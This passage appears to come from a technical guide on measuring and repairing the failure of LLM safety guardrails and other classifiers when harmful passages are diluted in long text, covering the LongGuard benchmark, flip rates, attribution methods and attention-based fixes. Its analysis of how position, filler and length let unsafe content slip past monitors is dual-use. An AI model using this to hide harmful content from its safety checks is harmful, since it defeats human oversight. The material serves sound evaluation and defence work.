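Copies add evidence as well as length, so neither the second nor the third row isolates its property perfectly. The two rows still help show whether a classifier fails on any long text or only when the decisive passage is a small part of the text.

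The tester should record the classifier's answer for each passage before and after the insertion. Pairing the answers shows which ones changed and removes the effect of differences between samples. With 100 positive passages and a true recall of 80%, the measured recall can easily be 8 points too high or too low. If the long and short texts contained different passages, an error of that size would hide a small effect. The tester should also report recall and the false alarm rate separately at every length.

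### The LongGuard benchmark

The largest test of this kind is the LongGuard benchmark, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026. It covers 13 guardrail models. Two of them can output "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", and the benchmark lists each of these two twice, once under a strict reading of that label and once under a loose one, for a total of 15 entries.

The researchers took users' prompts and chatbots' answers from 17 public test collections and built longer texts around them. The texts had eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768, with 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe texts at each length. The passage stood at the start, a quarter of the way in, halfway, three-quarters of the way in, or at the end. To fill the rest of each text, the researchers cut 500,000 English Wikipedia articles into pieces of at most 2,048 characters and dropped any piece that at least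 one of several guardrails marked unsafe. Each passage appears in two texts, at the same length and position, one filled with randomly chosen pieces and the other with the pieces closest to the passage in meaning.

Average recall on unsafe texts fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. (These averages count only the strict version of the two models with a "controversial" answer.) The models differed enormously, as this selection shows:

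| Model | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 | At 16,384 | At 32,768 | False alarm rate at 256 words | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
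| NemotronGuardV3 | 78.1% | 36.9% | 14.1% | 16.9% | 13.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

As the texts got longer, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's recall fell by 15 points and WildGuard's by 86. At the longest length, WildGuard caught 2 of 2,200 unsafe texts. Recall at 256 words gave no sign of this difference, since WildGuard's was slightly higher.

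Chen and colleagues' statement that recall falls "monotonically" (never rises) as the texts get longer is true of the average but not of every model. NemotronGuardV2's recall rose again from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768, far too large a rise to be chance with 2,200 texts. Recall also rose slightly for NemotronGuardV3 and Llama Guard 4 between the last two lengths.

False alarms became rarer for 11 of the 15 entries, and the average false alarm rate fell by 1.3 points, although the paper's text gives this change the wrong sign. Most of the models therefore answered "safe" more often for both safe and unsafe texts, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. A rough calculation for Qwen3Guard-Gen suggests that it would recover about half. The calculation assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe texts follow normal distributions with the same spread. The model's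 rates then imply that the averages of the two groups were 2.2 standard deviations apart at 256 words and 1.2 apart at 32,768. Lowering the threshold until the false alarm rate returned to 15% would raise recall on the longest texts from 33% to about 59%, compared with the original 88%.

The other four entries had more false alarms on long texts, mostly because of answers that the software couldn't read. At 32,768 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs did not follow the required format, compared with 36.0% for NemotronGuardV3, 7.5% for NemotronGuardV2 and 6.5% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. The benchmark counts an unreadable answer as wrong, which means a miss if the text is unsafe and a false alarm if it is safe. A real system would treat both texts the same way. If it blocks texts with unreadable answers, WildGuard will catch more unsafe texts than the table shows, and if it lets them through, the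 false alarms will mostly disappear. A tester should therefore count unreadable answers separately.

### Length or dilution?

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues built a control that lengthens the text only with copies of the unsafe passage, so the unsafe share stays at 100%. Recall in the control fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 percentage points, compared with 51 points when Wikipedia text surrounded the passage. Length alone therefore lowers recall somewhat, but most of the loss with filler seems to come from dilution.

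The control has two weaknesses. Copies of the passage fill every position, so the control removes both dilution and any effect of position. It also includes no safe passages, so a model that flagged any text repeated many times would do well without recognising anything unsafe. Repeating safe passages in the same way would have exposed this.

Recall also fell as the unsafe passage's share of the text shrank. When the passage made up at least half of the words, the models caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe answers. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% of the prompts and 33.6% of the answers. A passage can hardly make up so little of a text unless the text is long, so these figures don't add evidence for dilution that is independent of length.

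### Position and kind of filler

Unsafe passages were easier to catch at the start or end of a text than in between. For prompts, average recall at the two ends was higher than at the three inner positions by 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384. For chatbot answers, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points, but only the start had an advantage. At the longest length, the end position lost part of its advantage for prompts too, as recall there fell from 55% to 31%.

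NemotronReasoning, GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard did about 40 points worse when the passage to be detected was in the middle of a text of 8,192 or 16,384 words than when it was at either end. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard performed fairly evenly across positions, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly every passage regardless of position. A test that put every passage at the start would have greatly overstated the first three models' performance.

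Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher, depending on length, when the filler was on the same subject as the passage than when it was random. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only exception. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model more sensitive to risk. If so, related filler should also make safe passages look riskier, but the comparison covers only recall, which doesn't measure errors on safe passages. The higher recall also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the more varied a text's sentences are, the further its representation is from that of each sentence.

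Wikipedia articles are not much like the text that surrounds a harmful passage in practice. The researchers therefore repeated the test on six of the models with real chatbot conversations, program code and Chinese Wikipedia as filler:

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | At 2,048 | At 32,768 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% | −41.3 |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% | −34.7 |
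| Chinese | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% | −33.0 |

The same six models lost an average of 50 points in the main test. The loss is therefore not limited to English encyclopedia text, but its size depends on the filler. At 256 words, recall was already 15 points lower with conversations than with code, possibly because an unsafe request stands out less among other requests than among lines of code. Each figure comes from only about 50 unsafe texts, judged by six models, so small differences between the rows mean little. All the texts are also artificial, and nobody knows how closely these losses match those on real long documents.

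### Finding the harmful sentences in a list

A moderator may need to know which sentences in a thread break the rules, not just whether any do. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested how well three small language models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, could identify harmful sentences. They drew harmful and harmless sentences at random from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, numbered them, and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They repeated every setting 128 times with different sentences.

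One experiment fixed the number of harmful sentences and added harmless ones. Recall fell as the list grew, so dilution also affects models that must point to the evidence. However, the number of sentences the models flagged stayed close to the true number of harmful ones. If 10 of 100 sentences are harmful and a model flags 10, of which only 5 are harmful, its count is correct but its recall is 50%. Tracking only the share of flagged content would not reveal this error.

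In another experiment, they kept the total length fixed and varied the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall and precision for harmful sentences both kept rising up to 50%. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones, levelled off or fell after 25% because the models wrongly flagged more of the harmless sentences. The abstract differs from these detailed results. It gives the lowest share as 1% and states that performance peaks at 25% and declines when harmful content is very sparse or dominant.

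Macro-F1 is a poor measure for this comparison, because it changes with the share even if the classifier doesn't. Take a classifier that always has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%:

| Harmful share | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 58% |
| 25% | 57% | 76% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

A rise in macro-F1 between 5% and 25% could therefore come entirely from how the score is calculated. Recall depends only on the harmful sentences, so its rise can't be explained this way and is better evidence that these models find harmful content more easily when there is more of it.

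The models usually found the most harmful sentences when these were in the first third of the list, fewer when they were in the middle and the fewest when they were at the end. Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the start on two of the three collections. Harmful sentences made up a quarter of the list and were all placed in the same third, so that third was about 75% harmful. This placement changed both their position and how crowded they were, but spreading them evenly gave results close to the average of the three positions, which suggests that crowding had little effect. The low recall at the end conflicts with LongGuard, where the end of a prompt was one of the best places for detection. Which positions give the best recall evidently depends on the model and the task, so testers have to measure this for their own classifier.

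Explicit abuse was easier to find than implicit abuse, which relies on hints or stereotypes. Even without filler, when Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave Qwen one sentence at a time, it caught 87% of explicitly offensive sentences and 59% of implicitly offensive ones. An insertion test should use the same mix of explicit and implicit passages at every length, or a change in the mix may look like an effect of length.

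Their filler was harmless sentences from the same collections, mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments. Some of these probably resembled the harmful sentences closely, and together they didn't form a coherent text, so the results apply better to a noisy comment feed than to a report with one abusive paragraph.

### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 texts correctly. After the tester adds filler, 4 of the correct answers become wrong and 4 of the wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 8 labels have changed. If b is the number of correct answers lost, c the number gained and n the number of texts, then

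change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes when text is inserted. An operator can measure it on ordinary traffic because it requires only the classifier's answers with and without the insertion, not correct labels.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, used it to study retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. They attached the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. Five guardrails judged every question with and without the documents. On average, 10.9% of the judgements changed, ranging from 3% to 24%. The guardrails also judged chatbots' answers to the questions. Adding or removing the documents in the question changed 8.4% of these judgements, even though the answer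 stayed the same.

All the questions were harmful, so each flip either added a miss or removed one. The flip rate of 10.9% is the sum of these two kinds of flip, and the average rise of 7.3 points in the miss rate is the difference between them. The guardrails therefore stopped flagging about 9.1% of the questions and started flagging about 1.8%. On 1,569 safe questions, chosen because they resemble unsafe ones, about 14% of judgements changed.

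One document was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more made little difference. For GPT-oss-20B, the least stable guardrail on answers, the flip rate was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. The decline in LongGuard, by contrast, was steady. A 1,000-character document has about 170 words, so a 15-word question falls from 100% of the text to 8% with one document and under 2% with five. If dilution were the main cause, the later documents should have caused more flips than they did. The new layout of the prompt may matter more than the amount of text, which could be tested by running the same template without documents.

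Relevant documents tended to change the guardrails' decisions more often than random ones did. When judging answers, four of the five guardrails had flip rates 1.4 to 2.6 points higher with relevant documents, but the results for questions were mixed. LongGuard found higher recall with related filler. This doesn't necessarily conflict, because a flip rate counts changes in both directions. She and colleagues also found that a guardrail's stability on questions did not predict its stability on answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five on questions and the least stable on answers.

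Losses and gains can also cancel almost completely. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless words made from random letters in front of exam and factual questions. For each question, they compared the share of correct answers in 20 attempts without the added text and 20 attempts with it, using ten different sets of meaningless words. They call the average size of the change, whether up or down, the instability. They also measured the average fall among the tenth of questions with the largest falls.

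| Model and questions | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8% | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

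GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. The last row looks stable because its model answers only 3.8% of the questions correctly and so has few correct answers to lose.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another, so a list of fragile texts found with one classifier can't be used to test the next. Even ten tokens of meaningless text changed some answers. For GPT-5.4, these changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens, so the effects of a short insertion can't be used to predict which answers a long one will change. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the instability but did not remove it. The study concerns question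 answering, and newer models have appeared since, but the cancellation can happen with any classifier that makes errors in both directions.

Some apparent changes are due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 attempts will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average, even when no text is added to either set. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing both sets from the attempts without added text, and subtracted it from their results. Tests of a classifier whose answers vary between runs need the same correction. If the answers are supposed to be fixed, running the unchanged texts twice will show whether they are.

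The pairs can also be used to test whether filler tends to spoil answers or correct them. If it were equally likely to do either, a split at least as uneven as 12 losses and 2 gains would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the filler probably does harm. With 4 of each, there is no sign that filler does one more than the other, but the 8 changed labels still matter to the people whose texts were classified.

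### Controls for word count and padding

Different kinds of filler are comparable only if the tester inserts similar amounts of each. *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022) controlled for this when adding text to social media posts about disasters, which a classifier sorted into five groups using the words and the attached picture. The original posts averaged 12 words, and the methods of adding text added from a few words to nearly 40. The researchers repeated the short additions and cut the long ones until each was about 20 words.

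The classifier's F1 was 0.734 on the original posts. Adding 20 words of keywords repeated from the post lowered it to 0.726, and adding repeated random web addresses lowered it to 0.693. Automatically written picture captions lowered it to about 0.66, text from a language model trained on similar posts to 0.628, and text from another model trained specifically to cause errors to 0.571. Equal amounts of text thus had very different effects, and a classifier that withstands repeated keywords may still fail on fluent sentences.

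Experiments need a separate control for padding tokens, because inserting filler also changes how much padding the software adds. Many systems pad each text to the length of the longest one in its batch, the group of texts processed together. Masking should keep the padding from affecting the prediction. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested this on 180 classifiers they trained from scratch on five standard datasets. Changing only the padded length changed about 10% of the predicted labels.

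All of these changes occurred in classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, where about one label in five changed. None occurred in those based on the encoder BERT. The GPT-2 classifiers had padding on the left, and they added a learned vector to each token according to its column in the padded input. If the text has L tokens and the padded length is T, the real tokens get the positions

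T − L, T − L + 1, …, T − 1

A 40-token email padded on the left to 64 tokens occupies positions 24 to 63. Padded to 512, it occupies positions 472 to 511, so the network receives different position numbers for the same words even though it ignores the padding. BERT is padded on the right, so the first real token is always at position 0. Numbering only the real tokens, starting from 0, removed the effect in the GPT-2 classifiers, but the numbering has to be the same in training and in use. Qwen3, a newer model with left padding, showed no label changes because its attention depends on the distance between tokens.

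A tester can rule out this fault by running each original passage at the padded lengths that the longer texts will have. If the label changes before any filler is added, the cause is the software's handling of padding. The scores need checking as well as the labels, because a score can shift a lot without crossing the threshold, and the decision may become unstable if an operator later moves the threshold. When Kasa and colleagues changed only the number of texts in a batch, no labels changed at full numerical precision. In a common lower-precision format, the same change moved one text's predicted probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points.

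A classifier that gives every text the same label has a flip rate of zero. Kasa and colleagues therefore kept only the 158 classifiers whose accuracy was at least 15% better than guessing, which means at least 57.5% when two labels are equally common and guessing gets 50%. A classifier can also start giving every text the same label partway through an insertion test. ShieldGemma flagged none of the LongGuard texts at 16,384 words or at 32,768, so its flip rate between those lengths was zero even though it missed every unsafe passage at both.

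## Finding and repairing the loss of evidence inside a transformer

An insertion test starts from a passage that the tester chose, but when a filter misses a real fraud in a long email, the operator has to find out which parts of the text produced the low score. Two simple tests do this by changing the text and running the classifier again. They need no access to the network's internals, so they also work on a commercial service.

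### Deleting sentences, or keeping only one passage

The deletion test removes one sentence at a time and records the change in the score:

effect of sentence i = score of the whole text − score without sentence i

A sentence with a positive effect supported the label, and one with a negative effect counted against it. *AttriBoT* (2024), which applies the same idea to language models' answers, notes that the method needs one run for the whole text and one more for each part removed. A report of 200 sentences would need 201 runs.

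The keep-only test removes everything except the passage that a person has marked as decisive. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned both tests into measures. If m is the probability of the label the classifier chose, x the text and r the marked passage, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

When a passage accounts for the whole decision, comprehensiveness is high, and sufficiency is close to zero because the passage alone gives nearly the same probability as the full text. When investigating a missed fraud, the operator should track the probability of "fraud" rather than the probability of "legitimate", the label the classifier chose.

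The keep-only test is better at finding dilution than deleting one sentence at a time. In the newsletter example, the filter flagged averages above 0.1, and the whole email averaged 0.008. Deleting one 20-word gardening sentence raises the average only to 0.0083, so each of the 24 gardening sentences looks unimportant, although together they keep the email below the threshold. Keeping only the fraud gives 0.2 in a single run. If that score had also been low, the filter would have missed the fraud even without the newsletter, and the remedy would be better training examples.

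Both tests create texts with missing parts, which the classifier may handle oddly. Deleting the same amount of text elsewhere shows how much of the change comes from the gap itself.

### When two sentences carry the same evidence

Single deletions can also overlook the decisive evidence. Take an email with three sentences:

- A: "Your mailbox closes tonight unless you enter your password on our page."
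- B: "To keep your account, confirm your password at the link."
- C: "The garden looks lovely this week."

Suppose a classifier gives log-odds scores of 6 to A, 6 to B and −2 to C, and flags anything above zero. The table compares two pooling rules.

| Sentences left | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 | 10 |
| B and C | 6 | 4 |
| A and C | 6 | 4 |
| A and B | 6 | 12 |
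| A only | 6 | 6 |
| C only | −2 | −2 |

If the classifier uses the highest sentence score, deleting any one sentence changes nothing, so none of the sentences appears to matter. But deleting A and B together lowers the score by 8 and reverses the decision. If the classifier adds the scores, deleting either A or B lowers the log-odds by 6, but the probability falls only from 99.995% to 98.2%. This drop is easy to miss in labels or rounded probabilities, so it is better to record log-odds where available.

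In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in questions about long documents, where a figure may appear in both a chart and the text. They blanked out the place that the benchmark lists as the source of the answer, and then every place that contained the same fact. Of the questions that a text-only model had answered correctly, it still got 76% right after the first step but only 20% after the second. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step but became wrong after the second. Testing only one location would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), and the researchers made sure that each document extract contained a duplicate of the fact.

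Testing every pair of sentences becomes slow for long texts, since 200 sentences form 19,900 pairs. A faster method is to score the text many times, each time with a random half of its sentences deleted, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the score from which sentences remain. In the example, assume that an empty text also scores −2. With the highest-score rule, the average is 6 when A is present and 2 when it is absent, because B remains half the time. A and B therefore each get a weight of 4. The method finds both sentences but splits the credit between them. Yuan and colleagues found the same split in practice. When a fact had copies, the listed source got about a third of the credit it would otherwise have received.

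Another remedy is to find all the copies first and then delete them. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies and check each one. Blanking out the copies it found closed 78% of the gap between removing one location and removing all the known ones. Searching only for matching words and numbers removed the fact at least as thoroughly, but blanked out three times the area. Even deleting every copy shows only that the model needed at least one of them, not which one it used.

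### Why attention weights do not prove what caused a decision

A transformer's attention weights are easy to inspect because the network already computes them. They show how much each token contributes to the next representation, but not what it contributes or which label it supports. After several layers, the representation at the word "the" may contain information about the whole sentence, so a high weight on "the" could reflect a threat three words later.

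Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. The early work studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes words in order. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a decision, the weights should agree with the effects of deleting words, and very different weights should give a different prediction. Neither was consistently true. Across seven classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and deletion effects ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the task and label. They could also often find very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction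 was the same.

Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. In those records, a few words strongly indicate the positive label, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction. This task is the most like finding one decisive passage.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero and rescaled the others. In their main tests, on networks that weigh whole sentences, this left the decision unchanged for the great majority of texts. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to determine the label, as in the three-sentence email. Deleting an important sentence can therefore also leave the decision unchanged, so this result is weak evidence against attention as a measure of importance. They found stronger evidence by removing items in ranked order until the decision changed. Ranking by gradients often required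 fewer removals than ranking by attention. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, while a real network has to produce them all with one set of trained parameters. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) likewise found little benefit from attention in text classification, and warned against applying conclusions from text classification to other tasks.

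Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the attention weights contained useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the weights from the trained recurrent network, so trained attention is evidently not arbitrary. But they also trained networks that made nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, and advised caution about treating attention as the only true explanation of a decision.

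The two sides partly mean different things by "explanation". An explanation can be plausible, meaning it matches what people would point to, or faithful, meaning it identifies what the classifier used. DeYoung and colleagues found that attention often agreed better with passages marked by people than with deletion effects. In a task that involved checking factual claims against source texts, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the classifier's probability by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.034 for random words. Deleting words chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered texts, lowered it by 0.212. Learning from altered texts gives LIME an advantage in a deletion test.

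Transformers complicate matters because they have hundreds of attention heads, but this also makes a compromise possible. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learned how much to rely on each head:

influence of a sentence = θ₁ × (attention from head 1) + θ₂ × (attention from head 2) + …

They chose the coefficients θ to predict the effects of random deletions on 2,000 training examples. On new texts, the formula predicted deletion effects about as well as methods that make many deletions for each text. A plain average over all heads worked well for some language models and badly for others. The experiments covered summaries and question answering, so anyone applying the method to a classifier would have to check its predictions against real deletions.

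Changing attention directly is a stricter test of whether it affects predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in small language models. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve overall, and one model may have got worse. Two of the four models had only two runs each, and the researchers confirmed the increase only over short distances. Words like "of" rarely contain the evidence for a label, so more attention to a decisive passage might still help.

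### What happens inside six guardrail models

Chen and colleagues examined this in six of the models from their LongGuard benchmark: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuardV2, NemotronGuardV3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. They measured how much attention the last input token, where the model computes its verdict, gave to the unsafe passage, the Wikipedia filler and everything else, such as the instructions. They averaged these shares over all heads and layers.

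As texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, while attention to the filler rose. Evenly spread attention would have fallen by a factor of 128, so the unsafe passage still received far more than an even share. When copies of the passage filled the whole text, attention to unsafe content rose slightly with length.

The researchers then compared the logits, the raw scores that the model gives its possible answers:

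margin = logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe"

If these are the only two answers, the margin is the log-odds of "unsafe", and the model gives that answer when the margin is above zero. The average margin on unsafe texts shrank in all six models as filler was added, and recall fell with it. For several models, much of the distribution of margins moved below zero.

Length could have caused all three declines separately. To check this, the researchers computed partial correlations across 48 data points, one for each model at each of eight lengths. They removed the part of each measurement predicted by a linear fit on the logarithm of length, then correlated what was left.

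| Measurements | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The link between margin and recall was almost guaranteed, because recall is essentially the share of unsafe texts with a positive margin. The link between attention and margin is more informative, but something else could cause both. For example, detecting the unsafe passage in an early layer could increase later attention to it and separately raise the score for "unsafe". The 48 points come from only six models, so they are not independent, and the reported significance levels are probably too optimistic. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a causal chain rather than proof of one.

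The paper says the copies remove the drop in recall, but average recall across the full benchmark still fell by 18 points with copies. Either that decline occurred mainly in models outside this group of six, or something besides lost attention contributed to it.

### Testing the cause by intervening

To test for a causal effect, the researchers restricted which text the models could use. On unsafe texts of 8,192 words or more, the six models had an average recall of 47.8%. Recall rose to 70.2% when the models could use only the unsafe passage and the standard instructions, but fell to 24.0% when an equal amount of random filler replaced the passage. Shortening the input without keeping the evidence therefore does not make the models more likely to answer "unsafe".

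The models had no unsafe passage in view, so the 24.0% is not really recall. It may consist of false alarms on the altered inputs, or the filler's representations may still have contained traces of the passage. Removing all the filler lowered the miss rate from 52.2% to 29.8%, so more than half of the original misses would have remained, and a better method of handling long texts can't correct those.

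The second intervention concerned individual attention heads. The 5% of heads with the most attention to the unsafe passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received, depending on the model. To find heads that picked it out consistently, the researchers measured selectivity:

selectivity = (attention to the passage / its tokens) ÷ (attention to the filler / its tokens)

Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to a passage of 100 tokens and 80% to 10,000 tokens of filler. Each token of the passage then gets 12.5 times as much attention as a token of filler. The researchers ranked heads by selectivity at each length and selected the 5% with the best average rank. The language models from which developers had trained the guardrails already had similar heads, but after that training the top heads accounted for a larger share of the attention to unsafe passages in long texts.

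The researchers then multiplied the selected heads' attention to the unsafe passage by α and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. If the passage's original share is a, its new share is

αa / (1 + (α − 1)a)

With α = 8, a share of 5% becomes 30%. Multiplying by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. Applying the same multipliers to an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

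This is better evidence of cause than the correlations, because the intervention changed only the attention. But the selected heads may have had more effect than the random ones partly because the intervention moved more of their attention. A random head may give the passage only 0.1% of its attention, and multiplying by 8 raises that to 0.8%. A fairer control would move the same amount of attention in both groups. The intervention gained 6.4 points, while removing the filler gained 22.4, so weak attention in these heads at the last token accounts for only part of the loss.

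### Two repairs that need no retraining

Multiplying attention to the unsafe passage requires knowing where the passage is, so it is not a usable repair. Chen and colleagues tested two methods that don't need this information.

**Scoring separate windows.** The first method cuts the text into non-overlapping windows of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and flags the text if the model labels any window unsafe. A 100-word unsafe passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word window that contains it. The method works with any guardrail, including one available only through an online service.

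**Sharpening selected heads.** The second method divides the attention logits in the selected heads by a temperature τ below 1 before the softmax:

weight of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(zₙ/τ))

If one token's logit is 5 higher than those of 9,999 others, its attention weight is normally 1.5%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 10 and raises the weight to 69%. Like scaling attention with length, sharpening strengthens a distractor if the head already prefers it. Sharpening also requires access to the model's internals, and too much of it hurts performance. Setting the temperature to 0.1 in 10% of the heads lowered average F1 on 256-word texts from 82.7% to 79.0%.

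The best settings vary with length, so the researchers built a routing table for each model and each repair. It has 16 entries, one for each combination of eight text lengths and two text types (users' prompts and chatbots' answers). Each entry holds the setting with the highest F1 on a development set, or an instruction to leave the model unchanged. In use, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the original model. If it answers "unsafe", keep that answer.
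2. Otherwise, look up the setting for this length and type of text.
3. If the table contains a repair, run the model again with it and use the new answer.

The first step prevents a repair from undoing a correct detection, but it also preserves the original model's false alarms.

### What the repairs gained

The researchers tested both repairs on LongGuard texts kept out of the development set, two sets of long attack prompts, and two sets of chatbot answers lengthened with Wikipedia text. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated result for a filter that flags everything.

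| Test set and measure | Original models | Separate windows | Sharpened heads | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongGuard texts, F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% | About 73% |
| Long attack prompts, first set, recall | 73.6% | 100.0% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Long attack prompts, second set, recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Long chatbot answers, first set, F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% | 70% |
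| Long chatbot answers, second set, F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% | 50% |

Using separate windows raised scores by an average of 21.8 points across the five sets, and sharpening heads raised them by 12.6. The attack sets contain no safe texts, so a repair could raise recall there simply by flagging more of everything. On the three sets that do contain safe texts, the average gains were 22.1 points for separate windows and 15.5 for sharpened heads. F1 is a lenient measure on two of those sets, because unsafe texts are so common that flagging every text would give a higher F1 than the original models achieved.

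The two models with the highest scores before any repair gained little. Separate windows changed PolyGuard's average by −0.1 points and Qwen3Guard-Gen's by +1.8, while sharpening added 1.3 and 1.6. NemotronGuardV2 and NemotronGuardV3, which started with an F1 below 20% on both sets of long chatbot answers, each gained about 40 points from windows and 27 to 28 from sharpening. YuFeng-XGuard gained 22.7 points from windows, but 17.9 of them came from one attack set where 88% of its original outputs had been unreadable, so its gain reflects keeping the model's answers in the right format more than restoring lost evidence.

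### The effect on safe texts, and the cost

The repairs also made the models flag more safe texts. On the LongGuard test set, the share of safe texts wrongly flagged rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with separate windows and to 21.9% with sharpened heads.

The published averages imply that windows raised recall from about 53% to 84%. Precision hardly changed, but only because more than half of the test texts were unsafe. If only 100 of 10,000 texts were unsafe, windows would catch about 30 more of them but wrongly flag about 1,240 more safe texts, or roughly 40 for each additional unsafe text caught.

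An operator could also catch more unsafe texts by lowering the original model's threshold. If the scores of safe and unsafe texts follow normal distributions with equal spread, this would raise recall to about 69% at a false alarm rate of 29.4%, compared with 84% for windows. At the sharpened heads' false alarm rate, a lower threshold would give about 61%, compared with 71% for the sharpened heads. This rough calculation uses averages over six models, but it suggests that the repairs recover evidence as well as making the models more willing to flag text.

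Window size strongly affects false alarms, since every extra window is another chance for one. The table gives the average false alarm rate with one window size throughout, without the routing table.

| Length of text | 64-word windows | 256-word windows | 512-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

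Ordinary long documents could produce even more false alarms than this screened filler.

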